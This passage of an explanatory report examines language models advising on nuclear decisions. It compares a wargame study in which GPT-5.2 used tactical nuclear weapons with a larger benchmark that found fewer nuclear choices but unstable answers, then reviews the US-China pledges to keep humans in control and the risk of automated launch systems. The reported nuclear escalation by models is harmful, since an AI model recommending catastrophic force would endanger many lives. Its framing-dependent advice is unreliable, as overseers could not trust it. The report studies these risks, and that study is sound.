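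GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the difference. A warning of attack leaves very little time to decide, and it would be unwise to rely on a model whose advice might depend on how much time was left.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less readiness to use nuclear weapons. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

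The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's figures count every game in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, over as many as 40 turns, while those of Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's players were also trying to win. The more worrying result in the larger study is that the models' advice was unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases, so a leader who asked again might get a different recommendation.

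These experiments suggest that a general-purpose language model would be a poor safeguard against a staged event, because its answer may depend on how the question is framed, and whoever stages the event has some influence over the framing. The experiments don't show what would happen in a real warning centre. Neither study gave the models radar tracks to interpret, and none of the models tested is among the latest.

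### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. In late 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop.

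Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "The SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," he said, using the Trump administration's term for AI, which is short for "superintelligence" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The new agreement is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers conventional weapons, but it is vaguer. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

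AI Frontiers argues that promises not to delegate a launch are easy to make, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less confident that leaders would refuse. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Both could be right, since the first argument best fits the United States and China, while the second concerns countries that fear losing their forces in a first strike.

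A ban on autonomous launches would do little about a staged event, because a human would still make the decision after misreading an accurate radar track. AI Frontiers dismisses the idea of an AI launching nuclear weapons but takes this kind of error seriously. It reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The promises made so far cover who gives the order, but not the software that prepares the information beforehand or outsiders trying to mislead the chain of command.
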